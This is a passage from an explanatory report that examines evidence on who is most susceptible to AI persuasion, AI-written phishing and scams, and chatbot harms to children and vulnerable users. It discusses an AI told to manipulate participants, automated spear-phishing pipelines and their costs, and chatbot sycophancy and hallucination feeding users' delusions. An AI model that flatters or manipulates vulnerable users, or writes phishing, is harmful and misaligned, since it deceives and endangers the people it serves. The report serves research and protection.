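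A breakdown by country and condition would rule out at least one of these. Even then, the difference between India and the other two countries would have a margin of error of about ±7 points, which is larger than the AI's average effect. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind was releasing the materials needed to repeat the study, so other researchers could run it with a larger Indian sample. King also cautioned that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

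### Why Indian participants might commit more often

One possible reason is the size of the bonus. In the policy experiments it was $3 in the US, £3 in the UK and ₹180 (roughly $2 at market exchange rates) in India. Participants could donate as little as a tenth of it, so the smallest donation cost about 20 cents in India and 40 cents in the UK. But ₹180 buys more in India than $2 does in the US, so the sacrifice may not have been smaller. (For finance, the paper gives India's extra bonus as ₹180 in one place and ₹60 in another.) Indian participants were also more likely to sign a petition or ask for an adviser, which cost nothing, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation.

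Answering habits could explain both parts of the Indian pattern. Someone who starts at 100 on the scale, on the side the AI promotes, cannot report a stronger belief but may be very willing to sign a petition. If more Indian participants chose the ends of the scale, they would show less strengthening and more commitment even if the AI affected them the same way as everyone else. A tendency to say yes to whatever a researcher proposes would also raise commitment in every condition. The study did not measure either habit, but both are reasonable to suspect because Chinese participants' preference for the middle of the scale complicated the comparison of countries on spotting fakes.

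Commitment doesn't require a change of mind. The petition always matched the participant's final view, so people who had agreed from the start could sign it.

The policy results also reflect different topics. Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, while Britons discussed private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The health materials list the same supplements for every country, so health is the fairer comparison, and the gap in commitment was wider there. Even so, an offer to consult a health adviser may be worth more to someone who has trouble getting to a doctor.

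Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, with separate teams collecting the data in India and in the other two countries. They don't claim that the samples represent each country's population. They print the Indian materials in English but don't state the language of the conversations. If the conversations were also in English, the study left out most Indians, and those it included were probably more educated and more urban than average.

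### A direct test in three countries

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether a chatbot's effect differs between countries. They showed about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore real photographs, some with false captions. Some participants then discussed the claims with a fact-checking chatbot, others received links or a written explanation, and the rest got no correction.

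Right after the conversation, people who had used the chatbot were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones than people who received no correction (by about 0.1 standard deviations). The estimated effect was positive in all three countries. A week later, the advantage had disappeared, and the change over that week did not differ detectably between countries (p = 0.77).

The data are too weak to rule out genuine differences between countries, although Jaidka and colleagues take this as doing so. They calculate that the main tests within each country had only a 24% to 41% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. Differences between countries are harder to detect. One of their analyses found a clear decline of 0.38 standard deviations in India, while none found a consistent decline in the US.

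The countries also differed in ways unrelated to culture. More than a third of the American participants were 65 or over, while 40% of the Indian participants were between 25 and 34. The first American round also took place in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. That timing might explain why the chatbot had no detectable effect on sharing false claims in the US, though it made people in India and Singapore less willing to share them.

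### Whether trust in AI explains national differences

People in countries with more trust in AI might also be easier for it to persuade. The best experimental evidence on trust across cultures comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages, including Hindi in India, about everyday subjects such as food, then rated how human-like it was on a five-point scale. Ratings averaged 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

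Making a chatbot seem more human does not necessarily make people trust it more. In a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some versions of the chatbot a name, a casual style and a warmer manner. Participants then decided how many points to entrust to it in a game with real stakes. On average, they entrusted no more points to the most human-like version than to the least human-like one.

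Human-like design made Brazilians report more trust, and one version made Japanese participants report less. These results are tentative because only about 100 people per country saw each version. The researchers also estimated 108 separate effects (six countries, six outcomes and three versions), and about five would be statistically significant by chance alone.

People who trust a chatbot less aren't always less persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media. Participants who debated the "Chinese" chatbot had less faith in its good intentions, though no less in its competence, but they changed their opinions about as much as those who debated the "American"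 one. A label on an unfamiliar chatbot is a weak substitute for attitudes formed over years, but the result is a reason not to infer how easily people are persuaded from how much they trust the chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes to AI, which could have shown how trust relates to persuasion in each of the three countries. But they don't report the answers by country, and they asked after the conversation, which could have influenced the answers. For now, a country's score in an opinion survey on trust in AI can't be used to predict how easily AI will persuade its people.

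### Persuasion in languages other than English

LLMs can clearly influence people in languages other than English. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial with 2,671 parents in Shanghai and in urban and rural Anhui, China. Researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes, and parents in half of them had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of these parents had had their daughters vaccinated or had made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. The trial measured a real decision, and most families had to pay for the vaccine themselves. But the other parents had no comparable source of information, so the chatbot's persuasiveness may have mattered less than its availability.

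*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports an experiment conducted entirely in Hebrew with 200 people in Israel. Participants changed their answers to 19% of yes-or-no policy questions after chatting with an AI and 24% after chatting with a person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone either chatted with a partner or read a partner's arguments, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. The experiment also had no English version for comparison.

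In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), English and Spanish speakers read an advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund and divided £1.50 between the charity and themselves. Whether a person, an LLM or both together had written the advertisement made little difference. Spanish-speaking women who believed it was AI-generated gave much less, while other groups showed only small differences in the same direction. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and participants were bad at guessing who had written the text. Women who disliked an advertisement may therefore have been both less generous and more likely to think AI had written it.

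Simulated participants are a poor substitute for real ones when comparing countries and languages. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) found that simulated listeners were easier to persuade in Japanese than in English, but this may only reflect how the simulation behaves in each language. Simulations can also change the persuader's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues told their AI to manipulate simulated people, 64.5% of its replies contained manipulative tactics, about twice the rate with real participants.

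None of these experiments isolates the effect of language, because people who speak different languages also differ in many other ways. Researchers could test this better by recruiting bilingual people, randomly assigning each to hear the same argument in one of their two languages, and including a comparison group in each language. Until someone does this, there is no good evidence that a person is easier to persuade in one language than in another.

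## Acting on AI-written phishing and scams

A scam can succeed without changing anyone's opinions, because the scammer only needs the victim to do something. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that ask for a click, data or money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. For such messages, the earlier formula for expected harm splits into more steps:

expected loss = P(delivered) × P(opened) × P(clicked or replied) × P(paid) × amount paid

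Each probability applies only to people who reached the previous step. Groups can differ at any step, and not necessarily in the same direction. Most experiments stop at the click because researchers can't take people's money. They report a click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a test message.

### Delivery

Recipients have little control over whether a phishing email reaches them. BMO Financial Group, a North American bank, blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees every month, according to a Reuters investigation republished by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

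Ordinary spam filters may miss AI-written phishing emails. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran 3,949 of their test emails through a university's commercial spam filter, which flagged one. LLMs may make better filters. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 381 emails. It detected 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. People whose email provider uses a filter like that would receive fewer scam emails than others, however gullible they were.

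### Tailored emails at a German university

Czybik and colleagues, in a Berlin-led study, let their emails past the filter to see how people would respond. They sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, including researchers, administrators, technical staff and working students. The experiment was part of the university's regular security training, so employees knew that test emails would arrive in the coming weeks.

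For the tailored emails, an automated system searched the web for each person's email address, used small LLMs to summarise the results, and wrote a message based on the summary. Typical subjects were conference invitations and offers to collaborate. A security researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The generic emails were a password notice from earlier training and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

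| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, by LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Summaries of this experiment disagree about how much tailoring helped. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute behind the study, gives the gain as 2.4 times in the text and three times in its subtitle. The two figures use different baselines. LLM-tailored emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as human-written generic ones and 2.7 times as many as LLM-written generic ones. (Confusingly, the paper also uses 2.4 for the human expert's advantage over the LLM at tailoring.)

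Both ratios use the published click rate of 10.0% for LLM-tailored emails, which is clicks divided by emails sent, but the other three rates use emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered raises that rate to 10.4% and changes the ratios to 2.5 and 2.8.

A bigger problem is that the groups contained different kinds of people. The system could only tailor emails to employees it could find online, so everyone else got a generic email. Employees without an online presence were less likely to click on generic emails (3.6%) than those with one (5.9%), perhaps because more of their accounts were unused.

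Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have an online presence. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked, compared with 10.4% for tailored emails. The fairest reading of these data is that tailoring nearly doubled the click rate (a ratio of 1.8, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 2.5). Some of the difference may be due to the lure, since a conference invitation is not the same as a password notice. A tailored email only has to look as if it belongs in someone's inbox, which may be why tailoring helps more here than in political persuasion.

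More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. The click rate was about 12% among people with short or medium-length profiles but 6% among those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that the LLM reused fewer concrete details from longer profiles, and the resulting vagueness may explain the lower click rate. Alternatively, people with long profiles, who might include many senior academics, could be more careful. Their click rate on generic emails was the same as that of people with short profiles (5.5%), which favours the first explanation, but each group's figure rests on only ten clicks.

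The tailored emails cost about $120 in total, or 3 cents each. With a click rate of around 10%, each click cost about 30 cents. The human expert was more than twice as successful but needed nearly half an hour of work for every click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Criminals who once saved tailored emails for executives can now afford to send them to everyone, so more people are exposed even if no one has become more susceptible.

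The experiment can't show which employees were most susceptible, because Czybik and colleagues had no demographic data and analysed clicks only in aggregate, partly to protect employees from reprisals. The closest available breakdown by role is from two training exercises the university ran in 2024, in which 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. But the academics received a fake password reset for their email and the others a fake message from human resources, so the different lures could explain the gap.

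### A test with much higher click rates

Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different type of phishing email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and improved.

Several differences from the Braunschweig experiment could explain the gap. Heiding and colleagues used stronger models, and their participants had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked. The participants had also signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails", so they had reason to expect messages from strangers. Unlike the Braunschweig employees, they had not been warned about phishing. The rate for people who have neither signed up nor been warned may lie between 10% and 54%.

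With about 25 people per group, each click rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The groups are still large enough to show that tailored emails get more clicks than ordinary ones, which is what Heiding and colleagues planned for. They calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large effect.

Heiding and colleagues tested tailored emails on roughly 75 people, which is too few to compare kinds of people. Even if half had been young and half old, the age difference would have had to be about 32 percentage points, such as 38% against 70%, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The real sample was probably less balanced, because they recruited through flyers on and around campuses and through university mailing lists.

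### Older volunteers

With Heiding's help, Reuters tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, Carrier Management reports. The volunteers, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails, came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Reporters generated dozens of phishing emails with five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. Heiding sent several of these to each volunteer, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked.

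This shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people. The test had no younger group, so it can't show whether such phishing works better on older people than on younger ones. The figure represents about 12 people, so the rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

The article compares the result with a figure from Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of test phishing emails. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, while the 11% is a share of people who each received several emails and so had several chances to click. The reporters had also chosen the most convincing emails they could find. The comparison therefore doesn't show that older people are twice as susceptible, and the older volunteers may have done no worse per email than the employees.

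### Age differences in people's own inboxes

Field experiments that do include younger people have tended to find older people more susceptible. In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, which predates the LLM studies above, 100 younger and 58 older internet users unknowingly received a simulated phishing email every day for 21 days, while a browser plugin recorded their clicks. 43% fell for at least one email, and older women were the most susceptible.

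The 43% is much higher than Braunschweig's 10%, but these people had 21 chances to make a mistake. If everyone had been equally likely to click on every email, a click rate of 2.6% per email would have produced the 43%.

Younger users became less susceptible over the three weeks, while older users did not. This suggests that part of the age difference comes from how people adapt to repeated attempts, although the younger users may just have grown tired of the emails. Older users were also less aware of their own susceptibility.

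Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) ran a longer experiment for *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*. Over 30 days, they sent 60 simulated phishing emails to each of 182 adults aged 18 to 90, who did not know about the simulation. Each participant's susceptibility score counted how many of three actions they took at least once: opening an email, clicking on a link, and submitting information on the linked page. Older people had higher scores.

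The scoring makes it hard to tell which actions caused the age difference. Someone who opened one email and then deleted it scored higher than someone who opened none. If retired people have more time and open more of their email, they would score higher even if they were no more likely to click on a link after opening it. The difference might also come from clicking or submitting information, which would be much more worrying.

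### Recognising scams when asked

In studies, older people are not consistently worse than younger people at telling scam emails from genuine ones. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) compared 106 students with 108 adults aged 54 to 81. Each participant judged 48 emails, half of them scams.

| | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Scams called scams | 74% | 73% |
| Genuine emails called scams | 40% | 45% |
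| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

The two groups did not differ detectably in how well they told scams from genuine emails (discrimination, d′) or in how readily they called an email a scam (response bias, c). Both leaned towards calling emails scams. The data were about seven times as likely if the groups had the same discrimination as if they differed, and about ten times as likely if they had the same response bias as if they differed. A separate analysis of accuracy found that the small gap on genuine emails was statistically significant, so older adults may be very slightly worse, but mostly because they reject genuine emails. Older adults were clearly more confident but no more accurate.

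Participants were slightly more accurate on emails that seemed relevant to them, although Alberts and colleagues had expected such emails to fool people more easily. Someone who has an account with a bank knows what its messages normally look like and can compare them with an email that claims to come from that bank.

Other studies have produced conflicting results on age. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also gave participants a sorting test, with 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones. Discrimination between the two fell by 0.008 for each year of age, or about 0.4 between the ages of 20 and 70. By contrast, PsyPost's *Younger more extroverted and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable* describes a survey of 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which older participants were better judges.

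Recruitment probably explains some of this disagreement, since older people who join online studies tend to have better digital skills than others their age. The older adults in *Spot the Scam* came from Prolific, while the younger ones were students taking part for course credit.

*The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (2022), a systematic review, found no evidence that older adults are more vulnerable to online fraud than other groups. This is hard to reconcile with Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' review of earlier work, which found that susceptibility consistently increased with age in field experiments, although laboratory results were mixed.

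One way to reconcile these findings is that older people can recognise a scam about as well as younger people when they are looking for one, but look for them less in everyday life. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' data, people who did better on the sorting test were somewhat less susceptible in their own inboxes, but the correlation was only −0.21, so test scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in susceptibility. Both measures are noisy, so the true link is probably stronger, but a person's score on a test like this is a poor guide to how they will respond to real emails.

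It is also uncertain how far these results apply to AI-written scams. *Spot the Scam* used emails from everyday phishing, such as examples on websites that warn about it, and the clues that Alberts and colleagues taught some participants included misspellings. LLMs rarely misspell words, so if one age group relies more on spelling to spot scams, AI-written emails will hurt that group more. Finding out which group that is, if any, would require comparing age groups directly on AI-written phishing.

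### Cognitive decline and financial literacy

Age may matter partly because of brain changes that affect only some older people. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested their participants for APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Among the 46 carriers, older people with poorer working memory (measured by how well they repeated digits backwards) did worse both when sorting emails and in their own inboxes. Non-carriers showed no such pattern.

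This result needs replication. There were few carriers, and their average age was 42, so few can have been old. The key p-values were 0.036 for the sorting test and 0.042 for the inbox test, and the researchers had measured seven cognitive abilities, any of which might have produced a result by chance. The same ability stood out in both tests, which is somewhat reassuring, though the same people took both.

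All participants had normal cognition for their age. People whose cognition has begun to decline may be at greater risk. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite studies in which people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease were less aware of scams and described themselves as more susceptible to them.

Poor financial literacy, poor health and low psychological well-being are also risk factors in research cited by Alberts and colleagues. Some of this research measures susceptibility with a short questionnaire, with items such as whether people answer the phone whenever it rings. The questionnaire seems to have some validity, because people who scored as more susceptible on it were also worse at recognising scam emails in *Spot the Scam*. However, people with little financial knowledge may also differ from others in schooling, income and memory, so it is hard to tell how much the knowledge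 itself matters.

Financial literacy probably matters more when a person is deciding whether to send money than when they are deciding whether to click a link. Knowing that nobody can guarantee a 20% return should help someone avoid a fake trading platform, but it is little help against an email about an undelivered parcel.

### Reported losses by age

Official statistics, by contrast, come from people who have already lost money or noticed an attempt. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The averages below are total losses divided by the number of complaints, including those with no loss.

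| Age | Complaints | Total losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over lost almost 14 times as much money as people in their twenties. They filed 1.8 times as many complaints and lost 7.7 times as much per complaint. But the United States has nearly twice as many people over 60 as people in their twenties, so the two groups complained at about the same rate per person. Nearly all of the difference in losses per person comes from the amount lost per complaint.

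The equal rate of complaints doesn't prove equal susceptibility, because exposure and willingness to report may differ by age. Over a fifth of the complaints don't include an age.

A few very large losses pull up the averages. More than 12,000 people over 60 reported losing over $100,000 each. Median losses, which these large losses barely affect, differ much less by age. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, people in their seventies who reported fraud to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, lost a median of $1,000 in 2024, compared with about $417 for people in their twenties. AARP notes that older people tend to have more to lose.

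Some figures seem to show that young people are easier to fool. In *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*, Shimpi charts FTC data for Illinois in 2025. Among people who reported fraud, 41.5% of those under 20 had lost money, compared with 16% of those aged 80 and over. The median loss was $129 for the younger group and $1,500 for the older one. Teenagers may be more likely to pay once a scammer reaches them, or they may be less likely than people in their eighties to report scams that failed.

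Reporting habits can greatly affect fraud statistics. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Most of that rise must reflect more phishing, more reporting or changes in how people classify what happened, because older Americans can't have become that much easier to fool in two years. Much fraud also goes unreported. Older adults reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024 (ConsumerAffairs, *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*), but the FTC estimates that the true figure could be as high as $81.5 billion (Fox Business, *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*).

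The age pattern also depends on the type of scam. People in their twenties filed about 22,000 complaints about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, while people over 60 filed about 6,000. But people over 60 filed more complaints about fake technical support than all younger age groups combined. Scammers choose whom to approach, so these figures reflect whom they target as much as who is susceptible.

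### Cloned voices and romance scams

In 2025, the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million. People over 60 filed 14% of these complaints and suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else.

These figures cover only victims who realised or suspected that AI was involved, and the FBI warns that many victims don't realise how much scammers use AI. So the low share of complaints from older people could mean that AI scams reach fewer of them, or that fewer of them recognise the AI.

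Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Some used fake videos of celebrities or chief executives. Scammers also use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. These scams get a lot of attention but made up less than 1% of the AI-related losses.

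Even so, older people may be more susceptible to cloned voices. In some experiments they were worse at recognising synthetic speech, and a frightening call leaves little time to check. According to Fox Business, older adults reported a median loss of $2,210 when a scam began with a call, compared with $650 when it began on social media. But those calls are mostly from human scammers, and the FBI does not break down distress scams by age. There is little good evidence on who would believe a cloned voice of their own grandchild and then pay.

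Romance scams work more slowly, with the scammer building a relationship over weeks or months before asking for money. This takes a lot of conversation, which LLMs can produce with little human effort. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. One said it was the AI tool scammers used most.

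Victims reported losing $929 million to romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, but only $19 million in complaints that mentioned AI. Complaints are a poor measure of LLM use in these scams, because a victim who believes in the relationship has no reason to suspect that software wrote the messages. People over 60 filed 44% of all complaints about these scams and suffered 63% of the losses. They lost about $57,000 on average, compared with about $13,000 for victims in their twenties.

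The age gap in romance scam complaints could exist because older people are more willing to trust an online partner, or because scammers prefer targets with savings. LLMs weaken the second reason by making conversation so cheap that scammers can also afford to pursue people with little money. If they do, romance scams will reach more young people, and the gap may narrow even if neither group becomes more or less trusting.

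### Security knowledge and past victims

Few studies compare security professionals with everyone else, so the evidence on expertise is mostly indirect. In the Mechanical Turk survey, people who scored higher on phishing awareness were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. But one in ten of the Braunschweig employees who received an LLM-tailored email clicked, despite regular security training and a recent warning.

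General computer knowledge did not predict susceptibility in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study. This was a weak test, because participants averaged 0.95 on a computer literacy scale that appears to run to 1, so their scores varied little. The scale also measured knowledge of familiar symbols and terms rather than the ability to inspect a suspicious link.

Past victims seem to be at higher risk, at least of another attempt. In a recovery scam, someone posing as a lawyer or official offers to get back money that a victim has already lost. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Victims of recovery scams are past victims almost by definition, so the figures don't show how many other past victims recognised the second scam and avoided it.

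An 85-year-old retired physician was one of the older volunteers who clicked in the Reuters test. The previous Christmas, he had entered his credit card details after an email claimed that he owed a delivery fee, and his bank had stopped the $200 charge. The test email offered discounts for seniors. He said he didn't really need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked.

A single case can't show that experience fails to protect people, and neither can a comparison of past victims with everyone else. People who have fallen for one scam were probably more susceptible than average to begin with, so they could learn a lot from it and still be more likely than others to fall for the next. A better test would follow the same people before and after their first loss.

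## Children, lonely people and people in mental distress

Most persuasion experiments leave out children and probably include few people who are very isolated or mentally ill. They also test only a single conversation, so they miss influence that builds up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after they start sleeping badly and withdrawing from other people.

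Long exposure to a chatbot is not enough by itself to change someone's mind. When a chatbot covertly argued against adults' views on an economic policy for eight weeks, those views barely changed. But in the cases that worry clinicians, the chatbot mostly agrees with the user.

### How agreement can reinforce a false belief

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that chatbots contribute to delusions when a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with weaknesses of LLMs. One weakness is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Another is hallucination, in which the model makes things up. Together with research on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, the proposal suggests these steps:

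1. A person who is lonely, anxious or short of sleep tells a chatbot about a worry or an exciting idea. The chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't seem to judge.
2. The chatbot agrees. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of answers, which can reward flattery over accuracy.
3. Agreement encourages the person to disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains.
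4. The chatbot builds on these disclosures and adds details, some of them invented. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use LLMs, relays the proposal that chatbots in this way help to construct a delusion and don't merely fail to correct it.
5. The person spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who would object, then comes back to it with a stronger version of the idea.

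The evidence for these steps comes from different studies, and nobody appears to have measured all of them in the same people.

How much harm the agreement does depends on how much weight the person gives it. By the rules of probability, it should change the odds that a belief is true like this:

new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees if the belief is true) / P(chatbot agrees if the belief is false)

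Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of what a user tells it, whether true or false. Its agreement is then no evidence that a belief is true, and shouldn't change the user's mind. But a user who thinks it would agree with only 45% of false beliefs will treat its agreement as twice as likely if the belief is true, and so double the odds after every conversation. If they start out thinking a belief has a 1% chance of being true, they will put it at 24% after five conversations and 91% after ten. Isolation matters because a friend who disagreed would bring the odds back down.

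### When children trust a wrong answer

Young children tend to trust an unfamiliar machine at first, but they notice its mistakes. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults in a word-guessing game with a partner on video, either a small humanoid robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, players saw an unfamiliar object, heard the partner suggest a name for it and chose from three names. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four, and players learned the correct answer in each round.

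In the first round, 62% of the children with a robot partner followed its suggestion, as did 61% of those with a human partner. Guessing would have produced 33%. After their partner made one mistake, 57% to 68% of the children in each group still followed its suggestion. After two mistakes, 25% to 43% did so in most groups, but only 7% did among children whose human partner had gloated about misleading them.

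Older children followed the partner less than younger ones did, even while it was right. They were also less trusting than the adults, so trust does not steadily rise or fall with age. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school take a word game more seriously because adults now judge how well they learn words. The age comparisons were exploratory, and 98% of the children had a parent or carer with a college degree.

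Studies disagree about whether preschoolers trust people or machines more. *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024) reports that, among 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5, the younger ones trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that 180 Chinese preschoolers judged voice assistants and robots by their past accuracy but trusted humans even when those humans had been wrong. By contrast, PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which younger children leaned towards the robot and older ones towards the human. The studies more consistently find that children this age consider whether a machine has been right before.

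According to Scientific American, even four-year-olds look for more evidence after noticing misinformation on a platform, but children who never notice any do almost no fact-checking. A chatbot doesn't signal when its answer is wrong, so children may not notice the errors that would prompt them to check.

*Ask Me Anything* (2025) describes pupils who tested a chatbot with questions they could already answer, such as how big a T. rex was, and trusted it when it answered correctly. But LLMs are most reliable on well-known facts, so a chatbot can pass this test and still be wrong about an obscure subject. Children are also more likely to overtrust AI on unfamiliar subjects, according to research cited in *AI just keeps guessing* (2025). In one example, children accepted a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical.

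Children's trust also depends on the kind of question. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* compared children aged 4 to 5 with children aged 7 to 8. The older children trusted the voice assistant more for facts and the human more for personal information.

Children do worse than adults at recognising AI-made content. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed short texts and pictures, half of them AI-generated, to 37 children aged 6 to 10 and 49 adults under 35. The children were right 49% of the time and the adults 59%. Children who used more technology at home did worse, but the measure included televisions and games consoles, so this result doesn't show that using AI makes children easier to fool.

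### Teenagers and wrong answers

Teenagers often accept an LLM's mistakes, even on problems they could probably solve themselves. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) gave 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 eight maths puzzles written for pupils about five years younger. ChatGPT's suggested answer was wrong for half of the puzzles. The students accepted 52% of the wrong answers and 72% of the right ones, which implies a weak ability to tell them apart (a d′ of about 0.5). Students who thought for longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so extra time may have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers in general rather than better at spotting the wrong ones.

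Younger teenagers also tend to accept the questions suggested to them and the answers an LLM gives. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 40 French pupils aged 13 to 15 with no prior training used an LLM to solve science problems. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the LLM, and some of the suggestions left out essential information. Pupils used 67% of the incomplete suggestions and 79% of the complete ones. After using an incomplete one, they asked a follow-up question only 28% of the time.

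Many of the Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) blamed their own wording when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, and rephrased the question. That is sometimes the right response, but a student who always blames the wording will never conclude that the chatbot is unreliable.

Surveys that ask children whether they trust AI may not measure how easily it can fool or persuade them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) found that some participants aged 10 to 18 called a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even when they had built it to give wrong answers.

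### How many young people use AI companions

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on how often they must use one to be counted. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). In that survey, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from CSBA, an association of Californian school boards, gives the share of daily users as 13%.

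Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports much lower figures. In its autumn 2025 survey, 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Common Sense Media counted any use of ChatGPT "as a companion", which teenagers could interpret broadly. Pew asked about specific uses, so its figures are probably a better guide to how many teenagers confide in a chatbot.

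In March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. Gallagher (2026), in *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*, reports that 20% of the users, and 42% of the daily users, said they would find it hard to stay away from it. They could be emotionally attached to AI, or homework could just take them longer without it.

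### Loneliness and dependence

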